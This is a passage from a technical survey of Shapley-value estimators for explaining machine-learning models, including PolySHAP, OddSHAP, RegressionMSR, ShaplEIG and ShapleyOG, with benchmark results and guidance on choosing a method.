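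Keeping only the constant and the Fourier terms for {1}, {2} and {1,2} in the running game gives the surrogate u_1 + 2u_2 + 7u_12, whose Shapley values are (4.5, 5.5, 0). The surrogate matches the game on six of the eight coalitions, but is 3 too high on {1,2} and 3 too low on D. The corrections to these two values (game minus surrogate) are therefore −3 and 3. In the Shapley formula for player 3, the two coalitions have coefficients −1/3 and 1/3, so the corrections add (−1/3)(−3) + (1/3)(3) = 2. For players 1 and 2, the coefficients are 1/6 and 1/3, so the corrections add 0.5 to each player's value. This gives the game's Shapley values, (5, 6, 2).

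If we choose f before drawing the sample, the corrected estimate is unbiased, and its mean squared error is exactly V/m with f in place of h. Covert and Lee's unbiased version of KernelSHAP is the case where f is zero, so its noise comes from the game's values rather than from the errors of a fit.

In practice f must be fitted to data. If the same sample is used to fit f and to compute the correction, the correction comes out too small, because trees follow their training data closely and so have smaller errors on the sampled coalitions than on the others. The estimate then stays close to the trees' own Shapley values.

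Witter and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting. They divide the sample into ten parts and, for each part, fit the surrogate to the other nine and compute the correction on the part they left out. The average of the ten corrected estimates is unbiased. When the sample contains no repeats, the trees are never fitted to the coalitions they are tested on, so Witter and colleagues count the errors on the training coalitions exactly and use the held-out errors to extrapolate only to the coalitions they never drew.

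They compared cross-fitting with a simpler version that fits and corrects on the whole sample, using 112 combinations of a dataset and a weighting of coalition sizes. The weightings included the Shapley weighting. For trees, cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of the combinations, and the simpler version's error was typically 1.8 times as large. Cross-fitting took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long.

For linear surrogates the result was close to even, with cross-fitting ahead in 53 of the 112. For Shapley values, the correction on the same sample is zero because step 3 of the derivation makes the errors of the fit orthogonal to g_i, so the simpler version is identical to LeverageSHAP. The correction is also zero for PolySHAP at any order, because its columns always include the single players, so PolySHAP doesn't need it. Cross-fitting the linear surrogate removes LeverageSHAP's small bias, but the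 average error over eight datasets was 17% higher. Each linear function has a tenth less data to learn from, and removing such a small bias apparently didn't make up for that.

The correction is useful even without a guarantee that the estimate is unbiased. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues tested the same kind of tree surrogate with and without it on eight games, using about 100 evaluations per player. The correction reduced the mean squared error on all eight, by a factor of 1.4 on the breast cancer data and about 12 on the sentiment classifier.

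With ten parts, cross-fitted RegressionMSR needs a number of draws proportional to d/(εδ) to guarantee an error of at most ε times a weighted squared error of the worst of the ten surrogates. This guarantee doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters in the surrogate, but overfitting still raises the error bound because it increases the surrogate's errors on coalitions outside its training data.

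### Half the third-order terms can be worse than none

PolySHAP's experiments on breast cancer data, with 30 players and a budget of 4,749 evaluations, are the best available test of the rule of thumb. Fumagalli and colleagues fitted the same four polynomials with and without paired sampling. Unpaired sampling gives about 4,750 equations to fit all the columns, while paired sampling gives about 2,370 to fit only the odd columns.

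| Fit | Columns | Error, unpaired (10⁻⁷) | Odd columns | Error, paired (10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 5.5 |
| Order 2 | 465 | 2.9 | 30 | 5.4 |
| Order 2 and half of the triples | 2,495 | 2.3 | 2,060 | 20 |
| Order 3 | 4,525 | 20 | 4,090 | 3.2 |

Without pairing, the error rises almost ninefold when adding the second half of the triples brings the number of columns close to the number of equations. With pairing, there are half as many equations, so the rise comes one step earlier: adding the first half of the triples gives an error nearly four times that of the linear fit. By the rule of thumb, the inflation at that point is about 7.6, so the triples would have had to remove 87% of the missed variation to keep the error from rising. The observed error suggests that they removed about half.

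The last entry, the full third-order fit with pairing, has the lowest error of the paired fits, even though the data can't determine its coefficients because it has 4,090 odd columns and only about 2,370 equations. It still meets PolySHAP's condition that m exceed d', since m is 4,749 and d' is 4,525.

This pattern is called double descent. Error peaks where the number of coefficients matches the number of equations, because the one polynomial that fits the data perfectly may need huge coefficients. With many more coefficients, many polynomials fit perfectly, and a solver that picks the one with the smallest coefficients gets a function with less extreme values. This seems the most likely explanation here. It means the estimate depends on the basis and on the solver's rule for choosing a solution, and is somewhat biased towards an equal split, so it would be unwise to expect equally good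 results with another game.

The peak is even sharper on the NHANES health data, which has 79 players. Without paired sampling, the linear fit had a mean squared error of 0.012. Adding half of the pairwise interaction terms reduced the error to 0.005, but adding all of them raised it to 0.24, twenty times that of the linear fit. The full second-order polynomial has 3,160 columns, almost as many as the budget of 3,174.

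Some of PolySHAP's results are not near the limit. The table shows the mean squared errors with paired sampling for six games. The first four explain random forests, and the last two explain neural networks: a vision transformer whose input image is split into nine patches, and the sentiment classifier DistilBERT.

| Game | Players | No triples | Half of the triples | All triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
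| California housing | 8 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Adult census income | 14 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Real estate | 15 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Vision transformer | 9 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DistilBERT | 14 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

On the real estate data, including half of the triples in the regression reduces the error by a factor of 5, and including all of them reduces it by a factor of about 1,900. The leading error is proportional to the variation the polynomial leaves unexplained, so removing 80% of that variation reduces the error by a factor of 5, and removing 99.95% reduces it by a factor of 2,000. Most of the gain comes from removing the last few per cent, which is possible only if the game is almost exactly a third-order polynomial.

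On the DistilBERT game, the error is lowest with half of the triples. Including all of them gives 1.4 times that error, which is still lower than with none. Fumagalli and colleagues also ran a fourth-order fit with 1,470 columns on this game, so the budget must have been at least that large. At that minimum, which gives 735 pairs, going from 196 to 378 odd columns would multiply the variance by about 1.5. The second half of the triples seems to have removed too little variation to offset that increase. In the unpaired version of the experiment, moving from order 3 to order 4 raised the error from 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.5 × 10⁻³.

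### How many terms OddSHAP should keep

OddSHAP can keep some interactions of a given order without keeping all of them. Its setting η, the number of evaluations per column, controls how many it keeps. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues varied η at a budget of 10,000 evaluations (5,000 pairs) and compared OddSHAP's error with that of paired LeverageSHAP.

| η | Columns | Pairs per column | Variance inflation by the rule of thumb |
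|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 25 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | no surplus data |

At η = 10, the error was at least 6 times lower than LeverageSHAP's on every game in the comparison, and 62 times lower on the breast cancer data. The main figure omits the real estate game because its improvement was so large. If the rule of thumb is roughly right, the selected terms removed about 87% of the odd variation that the linear fit missed when the error fell 6-fold, and nearly 99% when it fell 62-fold.

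With more terms than that, the error eventually rose again, and the pattern resembled overfitting at η = 2. By the rule of thumb, going from η = 10 to η = 5 is worthwhile only if the extra thousand terms remove at least a quarter of the remaining variation. OddSHAP picks the largest coefficients first, so the later terms are the least likely to remove that much. The trees also have to rank the terms correctly, which becomes harder as the coefficients get smaller.

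Experiments with 5,000 and 20,000 evaluations showed the same pattern, with larger gains from interactions at larger budgets. A bigger sample supports more columns at the same η and provides more data for the trees used to select them. The default of η = 10 looks like a sensible compromise, although testing four settings on eight games isn't enough to find the best value for any particular model.

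### High orders matter in neural networks

Third-order terms help much more with random forests than with neural networks. To find out which orders matter, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues used the SPEX algorithm to estimate the Fourier coefficients of their eight games, with 100,000 evaluations per game. They then summed the squared coefficients at each order. This sum, the *spectral energy*, measures how much of the variation between coalitions comes from interactions of that size.

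In the six tree-based games, the energy fell quickly as the order increased, and interactions among more than five players contributed almost nothing. DistilBERT and the 16-patch vision transformer still had substantial energy at high orders. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues conclude that interactions of order five and above are largely negligible for tree models but remain important for deep networks.

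FFD-RD, a competing estimator, assumes that every interaction of order five or more is exactly zero and chooses its coalitions accordingly. It was more accurate than LeverageSHAP on the real estate and breast cancer games, but less accurate on both neural networks. When its assumption is false, its estimates are biased. PolySHAP and OddSHAP also leave out most high-order terms, but they fit the remaining terms by least squares with the Shapley kernel, so the omissions add noise that shrinks as the sample grows.

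Spectral energy is only a rough guide to the error of a Shapley estimate. It includes the even orders, which paired sampling cancels, and it weights all coalitions equally. The evidence also comes from only two networks, with 14 and 16 players, both of which replace absent features with a baseline. The spectrum may differ for larger networks or for games that treat absent features differently.

For a network like DistilBERT, dealing with this energy by raising the order uniformly takes many model evaluations. A paired third-order fit for 14 players has 378 odd columns, and the fifth order adds another 2,002. By the rule of thumb, keeping the inflation to 1.25 would then take about 11,900 pairs, but 14 players form only 8,191 intermediate pairs. Computing the Shapley values exactly from every coalition would take fewer evaluations.

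## Measured accuracy and running time

Most of the evidence comparing complete methods comes from two benchmarks, run by Fumagalli and colleagues for PolySHAP and by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues for OddSHAP. Both show that interaction terms can greatly reduce the error, but the best method depends on the kind of model, the number of players and the budget. A later method, ShapleyOG, has achieved lower errors than OddSHAP by using earlier results to choose each new coalition, but this takes more computation.

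### The PolySHAP benchmark

Fumagalli and colleagues used 15 games with d = 8 to 101 players. The model being explained is a random forest on tabular data in ten games, an image classifier in four, and the sentiment classifier DistilBERT in one. For each game they explained 30 randomly chosen predictions, with budgets from d + 1 evaluations up to 20,000, or all 2^d coalitions in the smaller games. They sampled coalition sizes uniformly for the polynomial fits, so the order-1 fit is LeverageSHAP.

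The table compares the mean squared errors of two of these fits with those of RegressionMSR and with those of permutation sampling, which draws random orders of the players and averages how much each player adds when it joins. All four methods use paired sampling.

| Game | Players | Permutation sampling | Order 1 | Order 3 | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 8 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
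| Adult census income | 14 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Real estate | 15 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Vision transformer, 9 patches | 9 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DistilBERT | 14 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Correlated groups (synthetic) | 60 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
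| NHANES | 79 | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | – | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.64 | 0.57 | – | 0.60 |

The third-order fit is the most accurate on the three small tabular games, where RegressionMSR's errors are 11 to 32 times as large. On the two neural networks, RegressionMSR has about half the third-order fit's error. Fumagalli and colleagues also name breast cancer as a game where the third-order fit does best. They probably meant at larger budgets, because RegressionMSR is clearly more accurate on that game at the table's budget of 4,749 evaluations.

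With 60 players, a full third-order fit would need 36,050 columns, more than the largest budget. Among the remaining methods, the order-1 fit has about a sixth of RegressionMSR's error on the correlated groups, but five times RegressionMSR's error on NHANES. On Communities and Crime, with 6,188 evaluations, all three have errors within 12% of each other.

The results for the smallest games provide little evidence about sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues report a fourth-order fit for housing at the same budget. That fit needs at least 162 evaluations, and the game has only 256 coalitions, so evaluating the rest would give the exact values with little extra computation.

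### The OddSHAP benchmark

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight games, again for 30 predictions each. They describe the budget as about 100 evaluations per player, though it ranges from 74 for NHANES to 115 for real estate. The next table gives mean squared errors for the four strongest methods.

| Game | Players | Budget | LeverageSHAP | PolySHAP, order 3 | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
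|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 1,440 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Real estate | 15 | 1,722 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Vision transformer, 16 patches | 16 | 1,705 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Independent linear (synthetic) | 60 | 5,521 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
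| Correlated groups (synthetic) | 60 | 5,521 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| NHANES | 79 | 5,864 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | – | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 0.75 | – | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Average rank | | | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2.62 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP performs more consistently than any other method, ranking first on the four largest games and second on the other four. RegressionMSR beats it on the two neural networks, third-order PolySHAP on real estate, and a fractional factorial design, described below, on breast cancer.

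In large samples, LeverageSHAP's squared error is inversely proportional to the budget, so we can convert its higher error into the number of evaluations it would need to match OddSHAP. It would need about eight times as many as OddSHAP on breast cancer and about six times as many on Communities and Crime, but only 1.7 times as many on DistilBERT.

LeverageSHAP and third-order PolySHAP have equal average ranks only because the averages cover different games. PolySHAP's average covers the four games with at most 30 players. On those four, LeverageSHAP's average rank is 3.75, which is worse than PolySHAP's. LeverageSHAP has a narrowly lower error than PolySHAP on three of them, but on the fourth, real estate, it ranks sixth and PolySHAP ranks first.

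The rule of thumb for variance explains most of this pattern. On DistilBERT, 1,440 evaluations form 719 pairs, and a third-order fit has 378 odd columns. Estimating these coefficients roughly doubles the variance, so the unchanged error suggests that the triples account for about half of the variation the linear fit misses. On real estate, estimating the coefficients also roughly doubles the variance, but the triples account for almost all of the missed variation, and the error falls by a factor of about 1,000.

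The third-order result for breast cancer is harder to interpret. PolySHAP requires more evaluations than columns, but the full basis has 4,525 columns, almost twice the budget of 2,281 evaluations. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the result. They may have used a partial frontier, or a solver that returns the smallest coefficients that fit the data.

One partial frontier in the PolySHAP benchmark has about 250 triples for 30 players. If those triples removed no variation, the error should be about 29% higher than LeverageSHAP's by the rule of thumb. The observed error is 25% higher, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out the other one. Either way, the result isn't evidence of how a full third-order fit would perform with enough data.

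### Why the games favour some methods

To measure an estimator's error, we need the exact Shapley values. For a neural network, computing them means evaluating every coalition, so the neural network games in these two benchmarks have at most 16 players. For tree models, TreeSHAP computes exact values with any number of players. Every game with more than 16 players therefore explains a tree model, and neither benchmark tests, for example, a language model with a 100-word prompt.

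Polynomials also fit tree models well. Fumagalli and colleagues used forests of ten trees with at most ten splits on any path, so no interaction can involve more than ten features, and most of the variation comes from much smaller groups. Sampling is unnecessary for the games that gained most from third-order terms, because TreeSHAP computes their Shapley values exactly. These games are useful as stand-ins for other models with similarly simple interactions, but we can't tell how common such models are.

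RegressionMSR has the lowest error on both neural networks in the OddSHAP benchmark, but it has a higher error than LeverageSHAP on two of the six tree models. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that tree-based games inherently favor RegressionMSR, because its surrogate is also a tree ensemble. OddSHAP benefits too, since it uses trees to select interactions. RegressionMSR's results don't follow this pattern, so a tree-based target apparently isn't enough for a tree ensemble to fit a game well.

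Games with the same name also differ between the two benchmarks. In the first, the breast cancer game explains a random forest and uses the trees to determine how to average over absent features. In the second, it explains a gradient-boosted classifier and averages over 50 background rows. RegressionMSR's error is a sixth of LeverageSHAP's in the first benchmark and nine times LeverageSHAP's in the second. The second benchmark also uses a smaller budget and a different tree library for the surrogate, so we can't attribute the reversal to a single cause.

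Fumagalli, Witter or both worked on most of these methods (PolySHAP, OddSHAP, RegressionMSR and the two adaptive methods described below). The shared software makes the comparisons consistent, but it also means the benchmarks are not independent tests.

### When error measures disagree

Mean squared error depends on the scale of the model's output, so we can't use the errors of 0.57 for Communities and Crime and 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Adult to judge which game is harder. We can compare methods within a game, but to compare errors across games we need to divide them by the size of the exact Shapley values.

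A few difficult predictions can also dominate the mean error. On Communities and Crime in the OddSHAP benchmark, LeverageSHAP's mean error of 0.75 is higher than its error on three quarters of the predictions. RegressionMSR has a lower mean (0.56) but a higher median (0.36, against 0.27 for LeverageSHAP). OddSHAP has a lower mean and median than both.

Many users care more about which features matter most than about their exact values. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore also report top-5 precision and Spearman correlation. Top-5 precision is the share of the five most important players that the estimate also places in its top five, and Spearman correlation compares the estimated and exact rankings of all players. Interaction terms improve both measures, but less clearly than they improve squared error, because least squares doesn't optimise rankings.

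In games with 60 or more players, PolySHAP does very well on top-5 precision, but the other methods clearly beat it on Spearman correlation. Fumagalli and colleagues suspect that the two results differ because of players with small Shapley values. If 90 of 101 features have values near zero, tiny errors can change their order and lower the correlation without affecting the top five. The lower correlation probably matters little to someone who wants a short list of important features, but it matters more to someone who wants to discard the least important ones.

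### When the regression takes longer than the model

We estimate when the regression becomes the bottleneck by dividing its number of operations by the number of evaluations. This gives about d'² operations per evaluation for PolySHAP, not counting those needed to solve the final system, and half as many for OddSHAP. The table assumes a laptop that does two billion operations per second.

| Fit | Columns | Regression time per evaluation |
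|---|---|---|
| LeverageSHAP, 101 players | 101 | 0.005 ms |
| PolySHAP, order 3, 14 players | 469 | 0.1 ms |
| OddSHAP, 10,000 evaluations | 1,000 | 0.25 ms |
| OddSHAP, 20,000 evaluations | 2,000 | 1 ms |
| PolySHAP, order 3, 30 players | 4,525 | 10 ms |

If evaluating a coalition takes longer than the time in the last column, the model calls take more time than the regression. In the OddSHAP benchmark's tabular games, each evaluation involves 50 model runs.

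The measured running times broadly agree with these estimates. Fumagalli and colleagues timed a vision transformer that classifies CIFAR-10 images on a laptop with a small graphics card. The model calls took so long that the differences between methods were negligible. On small random forests, where the regression time was noticeable, RegressionMSR generally took longer than the first- and second-order fits, but less time than the third- and fourth-order fits when there were many players.

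OddSHAP takes about as long as RegressionMSR and longer than LeverageSHAP. Its running time doesn't rise steadily with the budget. Below ten evaluations per player, the slowest step is computing the Shapley values of its tree surrogate. Above that threshold, OddSHAP only extracts the largest Fourier terms from the trees, which is faster. Above 10,000 evaluations, the regression takes up almost all of the running time.

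Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues also added an artificial delay of 0.001 to 1 second per evaluation and compared errors at equal total time. OddSHAP kept its lead even with the shortest delay. With a one-second delay, the results were almost the same as at equal numbers of evaluations, because the estimators' own computation added little to the total time.

### Fractional factorial designs

The regression methods above draw coalitions at random. Zhou, Mee and colleagues (2025) instead use a fixed list from a *fractional factorial design*, a technique from the design of experiments. It tests only some of the on/off combinations of several factors, chosen so that the effects of interest can still be estimated separately.

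Some effects cannot be told apart on the chosen combinations, a problem statisticians call *aliasing*. Suppose we evaluate only the coalitions of the running game with an odd number of members: {1}, {2}, {3} and {1,2,3}. The Fourier functions χ_1 and χ_23 have opposite signs on all four, so we cannot separate their coefficients using these values. Averaging ν(S)·χ_1(S) over the four coalitions gives β_1 − β_23 = −2.25 − 0.75 = −3, while averaging over all eight gives player 1's true coefficient, β_1 = −2.25. A good design mixes the effects of interest only with effects that we can assume to be zero.

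Zhou and colleagues' method, FFD-RD, assumes there are no interactions among five or more players and, like OddSHAP, ignores even-order terms. According to Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, its number of evaluations is fixed for each d and grows in proportion to d², so the user can't choose a smaller budget.

The design's mean squared error is 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the breast cancer dataset, where such high-order interactions are almost absent. This is about one-fiftieth of LeverageSHAP's error and less than a sixth of OddSHAP's. On DistilBERT, where these interactions matter, its error is 1.6 × 10⁻³, which is 21 times LeverageSHAP's and more than twice that of permutation sampling. Its error on the 16-patch vision transformer is 15 times LeverageSHAP's.

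Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues also list real estate among the games where the design beats OddSHAP. In their table, however, OddSHAP has both the lower mean error on that game (5.1 × 10⁻⁷ against 1.8 × 10⁻⁶) and the lower median. They may have compared the two at different budgets.

Zhou and colleagues offer a version that uses extra random samples to correct the bias. It reduced the error on the vision transformer about eightfold, to 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is still nearly twice LeverageSHAP's error. It made the estimates worse on most other games. The evidence on this version is limited because the reported mean, median and quartiles are identical for each game, which suggests each figure comes from a single prediction.

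### Choosing coalitions adaptively

LeverageSHAP and OddSHAP treat all coalitions of the same size alike when they sample, which can waste evaluations. Suppose we add to the running example a fourth player who never changes a coalition's value. The coalitions {1} and {1,4} are both worth 1, and evaluating the second gives no new information if we already know that player 4 is irrelevant.

Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, use this kind of information to choose coalitions one at a time. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value for every coalition along with a measure of uncertainty. It assumes that the values of two coalitions S and R have covariance

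σ² · Π β_j,

where the product runs over the players who belong to exactly one of the two. Each β_j lies between 0 and 1, and the method learns it from the data. For an irrelevant player it should be close to 1, so that the value of {1} almost determines the value of {1,4}.

Shapley values are weighted sums of the game's values, so the Gaussian process also gives a joint normal distribution for them, whose mean is the estimate. At each step, ShaplEIG evaluates the candidate coalition with the largest expected information gain, the one that should most reduce uncertainty about all d Shapley values together. If it evaluates every coalition, the surrogate matches the game exactly, so the method is consistent without a correction.

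Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues designed ShaplEIG for games that are slow to evaluate, such as those where each evaluation retrains a model. They tested it on 15 games with 8 to 101 players and at most 512 evaluations. On every game, it was at least as accurate as KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP, permutation sampling and RegressionMSR, except over short ranges of budgets. On most games, it was more accurate than all four at every budget. They did not test OddSHAP, which with 101 players and 512 evaluations would be below its threshold and return the values of its trees.

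The adaptive choice accounts for part of this gain. When Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues combined the same surrogate with leverage-score sampling, the result sometimes came close to ShaplEIG but was consistently worse. Choosing the coalition whose value was most uncertain often did worse than choosing at random. Evaluating a coalition with a very uncertain value can still reveal little about the Shapley values.

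ShaplEIG is slow. It normally refits the surrogate after each evaluation, and a run with 2,048 evaluations can take up to 23 hours, not counting the model calls. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reduces this time. It evaluates coalitions in complementary pairs and fits a Gaussian process only to the odd part of the game. For given values of σ and the β_j, this leaves the Shapley estimates and their uncertainty unchanged but halves the number of observations, which makes the main matrix step up to eight times faster. ShapleyOG also refits σ and the β_j only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, and between refits it updates the information gains instead of recomputing them.

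On the Communities and Crime game with 2,048 evaluations, these changes cut the computation from 18 hours to less than a minute. Across 15 games, ShapleyOG was 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG. Its error ranged from 0.53 to 1.48 times ShaplEIG's, with a geometric mean of 1.03, so it was only slightly less accurate overall.

Rundel, Witter and colleagues then compared ShapleyOG with OddSHAP, LeverageSHAP, RegressionMSR and three other non-adaptive methods. The 15 games had 13 to 111 players and came from explaining vision and language models, gradient-boosted trees and TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained for tabular data. Each game was run with 30 random seeds and budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. Averaged over the 14 games with the full range of budgets, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget. Its average rank was between 1.3 and 1.5, depending on the budget, while that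 of OddSHAP, its strongest competitor, was between 2.0 and 2.6. ShapleyOG reached the same accuracy with as few as half the evaluations.

ShapleyOG's advantage is clearest in large games. On all five games with 64 or more players, it had an average rank of 1.0 at every budget. Part of that lead at the smallest budgets arises because OddSHAP falls back to its tree surrogate, but ShapleyOG still ranked first at 8,192 evaluations. The results are mixed in games with at most 20 players. On the Forest Fires data, with 13 players, its average rank was between 3.1 and 3.4. Rundel, Witter and colleagues don't yet know which properties of a game cause this.

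ShapleyOG's extra computation is worthwhile when evaluations are slow. On larger games, this computation takes about a minute for 2,048 evaluations and about 15 minutes for 8,192. If each evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, 2,048 of them take only 20 seconds. At that speed, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner, since it can evaluate more coalitions in the time ShapleyOG spends on its own computation. When each evaluation took 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG had a lower error than every competitor for the same total time.

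If each evaluation takes 0.1 seconds, ShapleyOG's margin over OddSHAP probably narrows as the budget grows. In a large game, 8,192 evaluations would take about 14 minutes, and ShapleyOG's own computation would roughly double the total time. OddSHAP could use the extra time to run almost twice as many evaluations, which is about the most that ShapleyOG saves.

### Which method to use

The table below matches methods to the conditions these experiments covered. The boundaries are approximate, and those for neural networks with more than about 20 players are based on results from tree models.

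| Players | Budget | Time per evaluation | Method with the best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, tree model with a game that TreeSHAP supports | None needed | Any | TreeSHAP, which is exact |
| Up to about 14 | All 2^d coalitions | Any that makes this affordable | The exact Shapley formula |
| 8 to 15, few interactions above order 3 | At least three evaluations per third-order column | Under 0.1 s | Third-order PolySHAP with pairing |
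| 14 to 16, neural network | About 100 per player | Under 0.1 s | RegressionMSR, with OddSHAP close behind |
| 30 to 101 | About 75 to 110 per player | 0.001 s to under 0.1 s | OddSHAP |
| 30 to 101 | Under 10 per player | Under 0.1 s | Paired LeverageSHAP or RegressionMSR, with no consistent winner |
| 64 to 111 | 256 to 8,192 | 0.1 s or more | ShapleyOG |
| 13 to 20 | 256 to 8,192 | 0.1 s or more | Usually ShapleyOG, but non-adaptive methods win on some games |
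| 8 to 101, each evaluation retrains a model | Up to 512 | Minutes or more | ShaplEIG or ShapleyOG |
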